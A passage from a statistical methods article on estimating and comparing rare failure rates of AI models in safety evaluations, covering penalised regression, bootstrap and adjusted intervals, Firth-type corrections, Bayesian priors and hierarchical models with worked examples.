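(Akaike's criterion estimates prediction error from the fit to the whole data set, with a penalty for complexity.) The first two methods also had large errors in their point estimates when separation was common. Their intervals ignored the uncertainty about λ, so the low coverage has more than one cause.

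B-tuning was more accurate than Firth's correction with 80 people, but less accurate with 200 or 500. Firth's intervals never had coverage significantly below 95%, while B-tuned intervals did in 11 of the 54 analyses. For a second, more evenly distributed covariate, tuning by deviance generally gave the most accurate estimates. Prediction-based tuning thus failed mainly on the coefficient affected by separation, which is the coefficient of interest when comparing two AI models if one of them has no observed failures.

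Least-squares estimates are finite even with λ = 0, so the problem of infinite coefficients does not arise. With squared error, leave-one-out cross-validation also always shrinks at least a little when A has no failures. However, the mismatch between prediction and estimation remains, and the interval must still reflect the choice of λ. A least-squares version of B-tuning would estimate the best ridge penalty, *V*/*d*², where *d* is the true difference and *V* is the variance of its unpenalised estimate. It would work only with a variance estimate that gives A's arm some uncertainty, because the robust variance again leads to almost no shrinkage in Example 2.

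### Tuned and fixed penalties

*To tune or not to tune* (Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) shows how much one event can matter, using two data sets of 100 people that differ in a single outcome. In the first, none of the 20 people in one group had the event, compared with 9 of the 80 in the other. In the second, one of the 20 did. The least-squares rows in the table come from applying this section's methods to the same counts.

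| Method | 0 of 20 against 9 of 80 | 1 of 20 against 9 of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic ridge, λ tuned by deviance | odds ratio about 1.1 million | odds ratio 1.06 |
| Logistic ridge, λ fixed in advance | odds ratio 4.7 | odds ratio 1.9 |
| Least squares, no penalty | 11.3 points | 6.3 points |
| Least-squares ridge, leave-one-out tuning | 10.1 points | 0.2 points |

For the logistic model, tuning chose the smallest λ on the grid in the first data set and the largest in the second. When the software leaves out the only event in the group of 20, that event is very hard to predict, and heavy shrinkage reduces this one large error. In 500 simulated data sets of this kind, tuning chose the smallest λ 42% of the time and the largest 38% of the time.

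Least squares avoids the absurd odds ratio but is just as unstable. One extra event reduces the unpenalised difference by less than half, but the tuned estimate by 98%. If model A failed once after many trials without a failure, a tester using this method could go from reporting a large difference to reporting almost none.

In the main simulations, with event rates of 10% and 25%, tuned values of λ were mostly negatively correlated with the best values. Tuning tended to shrink least when chance had exaggerated the effect and most when chance had hidden it. Šinkovec and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ before seeing the data. For example, a tester might be 95% sure that an odds ratio lies between ¼ and 4. A normal distribution for the log odds ratio then has a variance of ½, and λ is the reciprocal, 2. The weaker assumption that the odds ratio lies between 1/16 and 16 gives λ = ½.

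The fixed penalty of 2 estimated the main coefficient more accurately than tuned ridge or Firth's correction did. But it suited the simulated effects well, and fixed penalties performed less well with irrelevant covariates. *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* modifies the tuning instead, but its aim is to predict individual risks, such as death after heart valve surgery.

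A tester can fix a penalty for the risk difference in the same way. Suppose she is 95% sure that the true difference is at most 1 percentage point in either direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation τ of 0.51 points. She also needs a provisional failure rate, say 1% for both models, to calculate *V* from the planned numbers of outputs. The ridge penalty is then λ = *V*/τ².

With Example 1's arm sizes, λ is 1.5 and ridge keeps 40% of the difference. With Example 2's, λ is 4.2 and ridge keeps only 19%, because A's arm is so small. Cross-validation does not make this adjustment. However, the answer depends on two guesses. With a provisional rate of 0.4%, for example, ridge would keep 62% of the difference in Example 1 instead of 40%, but the tester can publish both guesses before the evaluation starts.

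### Resampling an arm that never failed

Kitano and Noma propose computing intervals with the *percentile bootstrap*. The software creates 1,000 resamples, each the same size as the original data set, by drawing observations at random with replacement. It repeats the analysis on each resample and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the estimates as the limits of the interval.

No resample can contain a failure by A, so all the variation in the estimated difference comes from B, and the difference can never be negative. In Example 2, the number of B's failures in a resample usually lies between 4 and 17, so the unpenalised interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.7 points. A fixed ridge penalty multiplies both limits by the same factor. With λ = 1, the interval is 0.2 to 0.85 points, and no value of λ would make it include zero. Newcombe's interval for the same data extends down to −2.7 points.

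If both models in Example 2 had a true failure rate of 1%, the bootstrap interval would contain the true difference of zero in only about 64% of evaluations, much like the Wald interval. A fixed ridge penalty cannot change this figure.

In Example 1, each resample has a 1.8% chance of containing no failures. This is below 2.5%, so the lower limit of the unpenalised interval is about 0.2 points, the difference produced by one failure. If B had failed three times instead of four, the chance would be 5% and the lower limit would be exactly zero. The bootstrap interval, like the Wald interval, therefore excludes zero only when B fails at least four times.

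If the interval is to reflect the uncertainty about λ, the software should choose λ again in each resample. With this retuning, cross-validation removes the whole difference when a resample contains only one failure. About 9% of resamples in Example 1 contain one failure or none, so the lower limit falls to zero. Such resamples are extremely rare in Example 2, and the lower limit stays at about 0.3 points. When both failure rates are 1%, retuning would raise coverage only to about two thirds.

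Retuning can also interrupt the analysis. glmnet stops with an error when the outcome doesn't vary in the data being fitted, which happens if a resample has no failures or if they all fall in the held-out fold. This happens in about 11% of resamples in Example 1, so the analysis will almost certainly stop before it reaches 1,000. It is reasonable to count these resamples as a difference of zero. Dropping them would remove the resamples with the fewest failures and make the lower limit too high.

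A resample often contains copies of the same failure. If the copies fall into different folds, the software tests its predictions on a failure already used in the fit. This makes prediction look easier than it is, so cross-validation chooses a penalty that shrinks too little.

### Intervals that stop at exactly zero

In Kitano and Noma's transplant data, every penalised interval for the main comparison ended exactly at no difference (0.00 for the risk difference and 1.00 for the risk ratio).

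The penalty is the likely cause of this, not a zero-event group, since both groups of patients had infections. Lasso and elastic net set the coefficient to exactly zero in some resamples. If fewer than 2.5% of the estimates are positive, but more than 2.5% are positive or zero, the upper limit is zero. Ridge coefficients are almost never exactly zero, but when cross-validation chooses a very large λ, they become small enough to round to 0.00.

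An upper limit of 0.00 therefore does not show whether the data are compatible with no difference or with a small difference in the opposite direction. The unpenalised interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.10 to 1.43, so it included a higher risk for patients whose donors had more of the immune genes. The penalised intervals exclude a higher risk for these patients, although the penalty contains no information about which group is at higher risk.

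The same thing would happen in Example 1 with retuning. The interval's lower limit would be 0 because the bootstrap cannot produce a failure by A and cross-validation removes differences that rest on a single failure. A reader who saw the interval reported as "0 to 1.6 points" could mistake it for proof that B is at least as dangerous as A.

### Short intervals around biased estimates

A narrower interval is not necessarily a better one, because a penalty moves the centre of an interval as well as its ends. To separate this effect from the problems of rare failures, suppose that the unpenalised difference *d̂* is normally distributed around the true difference *d* with a known standard error σ. The percentile interval after ridge with a fixed factor *c* is then

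*c*(*d̂* − 1.96σ) to *c*(*d̂* + 1.96σ)

The interval contains *d* only if *d̂* is within 1.96σ of *d*/*c*. Because *d̂* varies around *d*, coverage falls as the gap between *d* and *d*/*c* grows. The table gives the coverage when ridge halves the estimated difference and when lasso reduces its absolute value by one standard error.

| True difference | Unpenalised | Ridge, *c* = 0.5 | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
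| 0 | 95% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 1 standard error | 95% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 standard errors | 95% | 48% | 83% |
| 3 standard errors | 95% | 15% | 83% |

Ridge intervals are half as wide as the unpenalised ones in every row. Their coverage stays at 95% only when the models are equally safe, and it is lowest when one model is clearly more dangerous. In *Asymptotics for Lasso-Type Estimators*, Knight and Fu (2000) derived the same pattern for large samples, where the bias from ridge grows with the size of the true coefficient. They warn that this bias may be unacceptable when the coefficient is large.

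A test of a particular difference gives the same result whether it uses *c d̂* or *d̂*, because the two statistics carry the same information. Ridge with a fixed factor can make the point estimate more accurate, but in a plain comparison it cannot shorten the interval while keeping the same coverage for every true difference.

### Why resampling can fail for lasso even in large samples

Lasso causes a separate problem that more data does not fix. If the true difference is zero, lasso returns exactly zero in a substantial share of evaluations, about 68% when the threshold is one standard error. A bootstrap distribution should have the same share of its estimates at exactly zero.

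The resamples, however, vary around the observed difference, which is almost never exactly zero. If the observed difference is two standard errors from zero, lasso returns zero in only about 16% of resamples. Larger samples shrink the standard error, but the observed difference is still typically about one standard error from zero, so the share of resamples in which lasso returns zero stays wrong by a random amount.

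Knight and Fu described this problem for coefficients at or near zero. Chatterjee and Lahiri later analyzed it rigorously in *Asymptotic properties of the residual bootstrap for lasso estimators*. They studied a bootstrap that resamples residuals instead of whole observations, and showed that its distribution does not converge to a fixed limit when some true coefficients are zero. A tester comparing two nearly equally safe models is in this situation.

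When the bootstrap distribution is wrong, coverage can be too high or too low. In the table above, lasso's intervals have too much coverage when the true difference is zero and too little when it is not. A tester therefore cannot rely on the nominal 95%.

Statisticians have proposed several fixes. *Distributional Consistency of Lasso by Perturbation Bootstrap* (2017) reports that Chatterjee and Lahiri solved the problem for residual resampling by setting small estimated coefficients to exactly zero before resampling, so that the resampled estimates vary around zero when the true coefficient is zero. It also describes Camponovo's modified method for resampling whole observations, which is closer to what Kitano and Noma do.

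Choudhury and Das (2025), in *Asymptotic Theory of K-Fold Cross-Validation in Lasso and the Validity of Bootstrap*, extended the thresholding approach to a λ chosen by cross-validation. Their bootstrap keeps the covariates fixed and multiplies each residual by a random weight. They proved that it works in large samples if each resample repeats the cross-validation instead of reusing the original λ.

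The simulations had 25 coefficients, 12 of them nonzero, with normal errors. Joint 90% confidence regions for the coefficients contained the true values only 55% to 61% of the time with 30 observations, but about 89% of the time with 100. An evaluation with 1,000 outputs but only four failures contains far less information about the difference than 1,000 normally distributed measurements would, so the number of outputs alone doesn't ensure good coverage.

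The threshold is also a problem for rare failures. The simulations used *n*^(−1/3), which is 0.1 for 1,000 observations. Even with the outcome rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, this corresponds to a difference of about 1.3 percentage points in Example 1. The observed difference of 0.8 points would fall below the threshold, so the method would resample as if the two models were equally safe. Each of A's residuals would then be −0.4 points, which is still too small to add much variance.

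Another approach uses lasso only to select variables, then refits the model without the penalty. *Asymptotic Properties of Lasso+mLS and Lasso+Ridge in Sparse High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2013) shows that residual resampling is valid after the refit if lasso almost always selects the right variables. In a plain comparison of two AI models, the refit restores the observed difference, and the bootstrap ignores the uncertainty about A.

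No repair of this kind works equally well for every true coefficient. Cai and Lee, in *Bootstrap Methods for Lasso-Type Estimators Under A Moving-Parameter Framework*, show that the bootstrap methods they consider are unreliable when coefficients are close to zero. This is true even for the *adaptive lasso*, which penalises large coefficients less. The adaptive lasso has better properties when every coefficient is either exactly zero or clearly nonzero, but small, real differences between models fit neither case.

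The simplest remedy for a plain comparison is to report the shrunken estimate with an unpenalised interval that handles zeros, such as the Miettinen–Nurminen interval. In Example 1, that could be an estimate of 0.65 points with an interval of 0.03 to 2.04. For regressions with covariates, a tester could instead simulate new outcomes under each possible difference, as in the parametric bootstrap for unpenalised estimates, and repeat the penalised fit on each simulated data set. This takes a lot of computing and has the same problems with the upper limit as the parametric bootstrap.

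### A simulation to test coverage

Kitano and Noma did not measure the coverage of their intervals, and the lowest event rate in the two studies of ridge tuning was 10%. A useful test for AI evaluations would cover much lower rates:

- **Failure rates.** Each model fails 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% or 2% of the time, which gives 36 pairs, including six in which the models are equally safe.
- **Arm sizes.** Each pair appears with 500 outputs per model, with 2,000 per model, and with 100 from one model and 1,000 from the other, in both directions. This makes 144 scenarios.
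- **Penalties.** The test includes ridge, lasso and elastic net, each with λ chosen by ten-fold cross-validation, by leave-one-out cross-validation, and in advance.
- **Intervals.** It compares the percentile bootstrap, with λ kept fixed and with λ chosen again in every resample, against the Wald, Newcombe and Miettinen–Nurminen intervals.

The plain comparison needs no simulated data sets because, apart from the random folds and resamples, an interval depends only on how many failures each model has. With 500 outputs per model, 0 to 30 failures for each model covers practically every result, which gives 961 possible combinations. A researcher can compute the interval for each combination several times with different random seeds, then weight those intervals by the combination's probability under each pair of failure rates.

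A second version should add five harm categories, with B's extra failures either spread evenly or concentrated in one category. This version requires simulated data because there are too many possible results to list. With 5,000 data sets per scenario, the estimated coverage of a correct 95% interval would almost always fall between 94.2% and 95.8%.

The analysis must keep data sets with no failures, which Sato and colleagues' vaccine simulations excluded. The researcher should also decide in advance how to handle software errors and report how often they occur. The results should show overall coverage, coverage among evaluations in which A had no failures, and how often each interval lies entirely above or entirely below the true difference. The last two rates matter because a developer and a regulator may care about opposite mistakes.

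Penalised regression is worth using here only if its intervals have coverage close to 95% in all the scenarios and are shorter on average than the Miettinen–Nurminen interval. The calculations above rule out the percentile bootstrap with a fixed ridge penalty. Its coverage should be about 64% when A has 100 outputs, B has 1,000 and both fail 1% of the time, and the researcher can also use this figure to check the code.

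## Shrinkage by added counts and prior distributions

Ridge shrinks the difference between two models' failure rates toward zero. An older family of methods shrinks each model's failure rate toward a reference value, then subtracts one rate from the other. The simplest of these methods first adds *pseudo-counts*, a fraction of a failure and a fraction of a non-failure, to each model's observed counts. A model with no observed failures then has a small positive estimated failure rate, so the standard error includes some uncertainty about that model.

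### Firth's correction adds half a failure to each arm

David Firth's correction keeps logistic coefficients finite under separation, and it works through pseudo-counts. Ordinary logistic regression makes the errors *Y*ᵢ − μᵢ balance out. Firth's version solves

Σ [*Y*ᵢ − μᵢ + *h*ᵢ(½ − μᵢ)] *x*ᵢ = 0

where *h*ᵢ is the output's leverage. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients. The extra term pulls fitted rates toward ½, and Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2017), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, explain it as artificial data: each real output brings along one failure and one non-failure, each with weight *h*ᵢ/2.

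In a *saturated* model, every group has its own failure rate. If model A has *a* failures in *n* outputs, each output has leverage 1/*n*, and A's part of the equation becomes

*a* − *n*μ + ½ − μ = 0

so μ = (*a* + ½)/(*n* + 1). This is the observed rate after adding half a failure and half a non-failure.

In Example 1 (0 failures in 500 outputs against 4 in 500), Firth's correction gives fitted rates of 0.10% and 0.90%. The odds ratio is 9.1 instead of infinite, but the risk difference stays at 0.80 percentage points because both rates rise by the same amount. In Example 2 (0 in 100 against 10 in 1,000), adding half a failure raises A's rate by 0.50 points and B's by only 0.05, so the difference falls from 1.0 to 0.55 points. Firth's correction therefore adjusts for how little A has been tested, which ridge with a fixed λ does not.

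### A correction that made a difference larger

Pseudo-counts can also push two rates apart. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* (Hashibe, Hongo and Shinozaki, 2026) analyses infections after 2,717 joint operations in Japan. Three of 195 smokers and 12 of 2,522 non-smokers had an infection. To adjust for how ill the patients were, the paper uses *regression standardisation*, which predicts every patient's risk as a smoker and as a non-smoker, averages each set of predictions, and takes the difference between the two averages.

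| Method | Risk if everyone smoked | Risk if nobody smoked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 1.71% | 0.48% | 1.24 points |
| Firth's correction | 2.16% | 0.51% | 1.65 points |
| FLIC | 1.95% | 0.46% | 1.49 points |
| FLAC | 1.47% | 0.49% | 0.98 points |

Firth's correction increased the difference by a third. The more seriously ill group included only six smokers, one of whom had an infection, so the pseudo-counts raised the infection rate among those smokers from 1 in 6 to 1.5 in 7. Those six patients account for about half of the increase. The correction would also increase the difference in an AI evaluation if the model with more failures were tested fewer times than the other.

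Hashibe and colleagues also ran simulations with 500 or 2,500 people, ten confounders and event rates from 0.5% to 20%, using 1,000 data sets per setting. At the lowest rate with 2,500 people, 24% to 90% of data sets had separation, depending on how strongly the confounders were correlated. They reported that under separation, the bias of Firth's method was roughly 50% to 66% of the true value, though their detailed results for the separate risks show bias of up to 95%. The bias was negligible when there was no separation and events were not extremely rare. On the logarithm of the risk ratio, it never exceeded about 3%, so the method still does well on the scale for which Firth designed it.

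Firth's correction adds half an event for every coefficient. The simulated regressions had 12 coefficients, so the correction added about six events to the 12 or so real ones. A rough formula from Puhr and colleagues then gives an average predicted risk of 0.74%, which is 47% higher than the true risk of 0.5%. The problem would be worse in an AI evaluation with four failures and a dozen coefficients, because the correction would add more failures than were observed.

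### Restoring the observed average

Puhr and colleagues introduced FLIC and FLAC, the other two methods in the table. Both make the average predicted rate equal the observed rate.

- **FLIC** (Firth's logistic regression with intercept correction) keeps all of Firth's coefficients except the intercept. It then chooses the intercept that gives the right average.
- **FLAC** (Firth's logistic regression with added covariate) keeps the artificial outputs in the data, adds a variable that marks them as artificial, and refits an ordinary logistic regression. The new variable absorbs the artificial outputs' 50% failure rate.

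In the simulations, both reduced the bias without inflating the standard errors. Their 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage in most settings, as did those from Firth's uncorrected method. Hashibe and colleagues do not know whether the same bias affects Firth-type versions of Poisson or linear regression, such as those Uno and colleagues proposed.

One can also penalise only the odds ratio and not the intercept. Rahman and Sultana (2017), in *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction*, recommend the log-*F*(1,1) prior, which Greenland and Mansournia proposed for this purpose. This prior has the weight of one added observation and is very weak, equivalent to being 95% sure that the odds ratio lies between 1/648 and 648. Greenland and Mansournia objected to Firth's penalty because it depends on the covariates in the data, which makes it hard to translate into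 a belief about an odds ratio.

The next table applies all four corrections to the running examples.

| Method | Example 1, rates for A and B | Difference | Example 2, rates for A and B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% and 0.80% | 0.80 points | 0% and 1.00% | 1.00 points |
| Firth | 0.10% and 0.90% | 0.80 points | 0.50% and 1.05% | 0.55 points |
| FLIC | 0.08% and 0.72% | 0.64 points | 0.45% and 0.95% | 0.50 points |
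| FLAC | 0.06% and 0.74% | 0.69 points | 0.19% and 0.98% | 0.79 points |
| Log-*F*(1,1) | 0.08% and 0.72% | 0.64 points | 0.28% and 0.97% | 0.69 points |

In Example 2, these corrections remove between a fifth and half of the difference, although all of them are meant to be mild. With only 100 outputs from A, the choice of correction matters a lot.

### The Agresti–Caffo interval

Agresti and Caffo (2000), in *Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions*, add a whole failure and a whole non-failure to each arm and then compute the usual Wald interval. If B has *b* failures in *m* outputs, the adjusted rates are *p̃* = (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 2) and *q̃* = (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 2), and the interval is

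*q̃* − *p̃* ± 1.96 √[*p̃*(1 − *p̃*)/(*n* + 2) + *q̃*(1 − *q̃*)/(*m* + 2)]

This interval runs from −0.16 to 1.75 points in Example 1 and from −1.90 to 2.14 points in Example 2. Both ranges include zero, which the Wald interval excluded in both examples.

Agresti and Caffo checked 10,000 random settings with 10 to 30 observations per group and true rates from 0% to 100%. Coverage fell below 93% in 57% of the settings for the Wald interval and in 0.2% for their interval. The lowest coverage of their interval was 92%, compared with 86% for Newcombe's. Few of these settings resemble a safety evaluation, but they found that their interval is conservative when both rates are near zero, with coverage well above 95%. In the two rare-failure situations from the section on unpenalised intervals, its coverage is above 99%.

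When the arms are unequal in size, the point estimate can have the opposite sign to the observed difference. Suppose A has no failures in 50 outputs and B has 10 in 1,000. The adjusted rates are 1/52, or 1.9%, for A and 11/1,002, or 1.1%, for B, so the model that never failed has the higher estimated failure rate. The interval for B minus A, −4.6 to 3.0 points, is centred below zero. Against this B, the reversal happens whenever A has no failures in 89 outputs or fewer. With Firth's half-counts, it happens at 46 or fewer.

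Ridge with one predictor cannot reverse the sign of the observed difference, because it multiplies that difference by a positive number. FLAC and the log-*F* prior cannot reverse it either, because they pull the odds ratio toward 1 but not past it. Agresti and Caffo used equal counts because they wanted a rule that was easy to teach, and they did not claim that equal counts were optimal.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues) shows that adding counts in this way ranks AI models in the same order as their average accuracy. This holds when every model has the same number of trials, as on most benchmarks, but it can fail when the numbers differ, as in the reversal above.

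The cause is that the pseudo-counts have a failure rate of 50%. For odds ratios, *On Logit Confidence Intervals for the Odds Ratio with Small Samples* (Agresti, 1999) found better coverage when the added counts pull the data toward *independence*, meaning equal rates in both groups. A tester could similarly give each arm two artificial outputs with the pooled failure rate of 0.95%. A's rate would then be 0.04% and B's 1.0%, in the right order. But A's rate would again be so close to zero that the Wald formula would give it almost no uncertainty. Pseudo-counts with a high failure rate distort the estimate, but that high rate also makes the interval wide enough.

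### Beta priors

Bayesian statistics gives these added counts a meaning. A *prior distribution* describes what the tester believes about a failure rate before the evaluation, and a *posterior distribution* describes what she should believe afterwards. For a single rate, the usual prior is a *beta distribution*, Beta(α, β), with mean α/(α + β). After *a* failures in *n* outputs, the posterior is

Beta(α + *a*, β + *n* − *a*)

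so the prior acts like α earlier failures and β earlier non-failures. A *flat prior*, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and has the same posterior mean as the Agresti–Caffo rate. The *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(½, ½), favours rates near 0% and 100% and gives Firth's rate.

To compare two models, the software draws many pairs of rates from the two posteriors and subtracts one rate from the other in each pair. The middle 95% of the differences form a *credible interval*. The table compares these priors with an informative one, Beta(1, 199), which has a mean of 0.5% and counts as much as 200 outputs.

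| Prior for each model | Example 1, difference in points | Chance that B is worse | Example 2, difference in points | Chance that B is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.80 (−0.04 to 1.88) | 97% | 0.12 (−2.5 to 1.5) | 65% |
| Jeffreys | 0.80 (0.08 to 1.81) | 99% | 0.55 (−1.5 to 1.6) | 84% |
| Beta(1, 199) | 0.57 (−0.03 to 1.35) | 97% | 0.58 (−0.4 to 1.3) | 91% |

The choice of prior makes little difference to the probabilities in Example 1, but in Example 2 it moves the chance that B is worse from 65% to 91%. A flat prior is implausible for a safety-trained model because it makes a failure rate above 10% nine times as likely as one below, and 100 outputs are too few to remove its influence. The informative prior is the same for both models, but B has enough data to show that its rate is probably above the expected 0.5%, while A has so little that its estimate depends mostly on the prior.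 Using the same prior for both models is therefore not neutral when their sample sizes differ.

All three priors avoid the main fault of the Wald interval. With Example 2's arm sizes and no failures by A, the Wald interval excludes zero once B has four failures. The Jeffreys prior's interval excludes zero once B has 26 failures, and the flat prior's once B has 37, which is close to the 38 needed under the pooled score test.

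Credible intervals also work when neither model fails. With flat priors and 500 outputs from each model, the 95% interval for the difference in failure rates is −0.6 to 0.6 percentage points. With 50,000 outputs from each, it is −0.006 to 0.006 points. The ridge estimate is exactly zero in both cases.

### Where a prior can come from

A tester has to defend a prior that can move a probability from 65% to 91%. In *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) respond to the objection that priors are subjective. They argue that a stated prior is open to criticism and that evaluators usually know something relevant, such as how models from the same developer performed or how hard the test is. They recommend mildly informative priors and a *prior predictive check*, in which the tester simulates results from the prior alone and asks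 whether they look plausible.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) adopts non-Bayesian methods for AI evaluation but acknowledges that Bayesian methods offer more principled inference in small studies.

Earlier models are the obvious but risky source of a prior. Suppose a developer's previous model failed once in 2,000 outputs and the new one fails four times in 500, so the observed rate rises sixteenfold, from 0.05% to 0.8%. If the tester starts from the Jeffreys prior and counts the old results in full, the new model's estimated failure rate is 0.22%, which misses most of the increase. Counting each old output as a tenth of an output gives 0.66%. The right discount depends on how much the developer changed, which the tester may not know. A developer could also choose which earlier models to include, so the choice is much easier to trust if the tester publishes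 the prior before the evaluation and also reports the results under a flat or Jeffreys prior.

### Ridge as a prior on the difference

Ridge corresponds to a prior too, but on the difference instead of the two rates. Suppose the observed difference *d̂* varies normally around the true one with variance *V*, and the tester's prior for the true difference is normal, centred on zero, with standard deviation τ. The posterior mean is then *c d̂*, with

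*c* = τ²/(τ² + *V*)

This is the ridge estimate with λ = *V*/τ², the fixed penalty from the section on penalty strength.

The standard deviation of the posterior, √(*cV*), is larger than the standard error of the ridge estimate, *c*√*V*. The standard error measures only how much the ridge estimate varies between evaluations, while the posterior standard deviation also includes possible error from shrinkage. With the earlier prior (a 95% probability that the difference is at most 1 point in either direction) and a provisional failure rate of 1%, ridge shrinks the difference in Example 1 to 0.32 points. An interval based on the ridge standard error would run from −0.17 to 0.81, while the credible interval runs from −0.46 to 1.09.

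A 95% credible interval contains the true difference 95% of the time on average, over true differences drawn from the prior. If the true difference were 2 points, which is nearly impossible under this prior, the interval would usually miss it. Shrunken intervals therefore still have lower coverage for large differences, but the tester has at least stated which differences she considers unlikely.

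In logistic regression, Rahman and Sultana found the same tradeoff between bias and variance. They simulated data sets of 120 people with an event rate of 5.5% and a true coefficient of 0.9 for a binary predictor. Ridge, with λ chosen by cross-validation, estimated 0.58 on average, compared with 0.87 for Firth's correction, but its mean squared error was less than half as large (0.36 against 0.76). These averages exclude data sets in which the software did not converge, which made up as many as 51% of the data sets for ridge.

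Unlike separate beta priors, a normal prior on the difference does not constrain the overall failure rate, so it cannot pull two rare rates toward 50%. But it ignores that failure rates cannot be negative, and it needs a value for *V*, which cannot be estimated reliably from the data when A has no failures.

### A separate prior for every prompt

Kher and colleagues instead give each prompt its own beta prior. Their work extends *Bayesian Evaluation of Blackbox LLM Behavior*, a 2025 workshop paper by Longjohn and colleagues.

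They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of such prompts. With *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely next word or word fragment, the model refused 98. They then generated 50 random responses to each prompt and used the Jeffreys prior, because they expected most refusal probabilities to be close to 0% or 100%. The most likely number of prompts with a refusal probability above 95% was 94, fewer than the 98 refused with greedy decoding, and the model almost never refused at least one of the prompts. They had no such expectation for a second test, which compared two models' answers to 80 ordinary prompts, so they used flat priors. They estimated that one model's answer wins at least 75% of the time on 23 of those prompts.

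With few responses per prompt, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. If a model refuses a prompt 10 times out of 10, the chance that its refusal probability exceeds 95% is 43% with a flat prior and 70% with the Jeffreys prior. After 50 refusals out of 50, the chances are 93% and 98%.

Giving each prompt a separate prior causes a bigger problem if the tester wants the average failure rate. Suppose a model receives 100 prompts 10 times each and refuses every time, so there are no failures in 1,000 outputs. The Jeffreys prior gives every prompt an estimated failure rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%, so the average is also 4.5%, with a credible interval of about 3.4% to 5.7%. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 0.3%. Each prior is weak, adding only half a failure, but together they add 50. Firth's correction went wrong in the infection simulations for the same reason, since it adds half an event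 for every coefficient. Kher and colleagues list the assumption that prompts are independent as a limitation and suggest relaxing it with hierarchical models.

### Hierarchical models

A *hierarchical model* estimates the prior from the data. It treats the failure rates of several groups, such as prompts, harm categories or AI models, as draws from one common distribution, and it learns that distribution's centre and spread along with the rates. If the common distribution is a beta with mean μ and weight φ, a group with *a* failures in *n* outputs gets the estimate

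(*a* + μφ)/(*n* + φ)

This has the same form as the pseudo-count formulas, except that the artificial outputs fail at the rate of comparable groups instead of half the time.

In the five-category version of Example 1, B had three failures on cyberattacks, one on weapons and none in the other three categories, with 100 outputs in each. If μ is 0.8% and φ is 100, the hierarchical model's estimates are 1.9% for cyberattacks, 0.9% for weapons and 0.4% for each of the others. Ridge gave the same estimates when it halved each category's departure from the average. The methods differ when categories vary in size. The hierarchical model reduces an observed rate of 5% to 1.5% if it comes from one failure in 20 outputs, but only to 4.6% if it comes from 50 failures in 1,000. Ridge with standardised predictors shrinks large and small categories by the same proportion.

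Luettgau and colleagues applied such models to three sets of results:

- **One model, two subjects.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all questions would mostly reflect reasoning, whereas the hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two.
- **Two models, four benchmarks.** GPT-4o did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a data-science test (47–53% against 34–40%) and on a reading test (80–83% against 75–78%).
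- **Four models on GAIA.** This benchmark has 165 tasks for AI agents, with about 10 attempts per task and model and 11,650 attempts in total. Models usually passed or failed a task every time. A *beta-binomial* model, which gives each task its own success rate, predicted the results better than a model without that extra variation.

A later study with the same software, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that methods that ignore the grouping gave biased estimates and could suggest false differences between models. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that respects the grouping.

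None of these tests involved rare failures, for which the priors in the published examples are unsuitable. In the comparison of two models, the prior for the overall log-odds is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under this prior, the success rate has a 95% probability of lying between 12% and 88%, and the failure rate has about a two-in-a-million chance of being below 1%. With four failures in 1,000 outputs, this prior alone would raise the estimated failure rate from 0.4% to about 0.9%. The prior for the spread between models is also tight, with a typical size of 0.1 on the log-odds scale. In a simplified version with only these two priors, the difference in Example 1 would shrink from 0.8 points to less than 0.05. Such priors have little effect with thousands of questions and hundreds of errors, but four failures are too few to outweigh them. The prior predictive check that Luettgau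 and colleagues recommend would immediately reveal the problem.

Even with better priors, the spread is hard to estimate because rare failures contain little information about it. Four failures are too few to show whether the groups differ by more than chance. Comparing just two AI models is harder still, since they provide only one difference from which to estimate the spread. The prior for the spread then determines the amount of shrinkage, much as a fixed λ does in ridge regression.

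Sharing information between groups also assumes that, before seeing the results, the tester has no reason to expect any particular group to differ from the rest. That is often reasonable for similar harm categories, but not if one category is in a language that the model's safety training covered poorly, or if one of the models has had its safeguards removed. Results from the safe groups would then pull down the estimated failure rate for the dangerous one. A tester who knows about such a difference can include it as a variable in the statistical model, so that only similar groups share information.

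Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as equivalent in performance if one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe when one model has had few trials. With flat priors in Example 2, the shortest 95% interval for A's failure rate runs from 0% to 2.9%, and B's lies well inside it, so the models would count as equivalent even though A could be more than 2 percentage points worse. Testing A less would widen its interval and make the models more likely to count as equivalent. It is safer to calculate the posterior probability that the difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. In Example 2, with a margin of half a percentage point, that probability is only 37%.

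## Repeated prompts, grading errors and ways to observe more failures

The calculations so far assume that outputs are independent and that the grader makes no mistakes. In practice, both models usually answer the same prompts, often several times, and the grader is often another language model. A tester who ignores this can easily overstate the evidence.

### When both models answer the same prompts

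Suppose each model answers the same *n* prompts once. Let *u* be the number of prompts on which only B fails and *v* the number on which only A fails. These prompts are the *discordant pairs*. Prompts on which both models fail, or neither does, cancel out of the difference, so the estimate and its variance are

difference = (*u* − *v*)/*n*

variance = [*u* + *v* − (*u* − *v*)²/*n*]/*n*²

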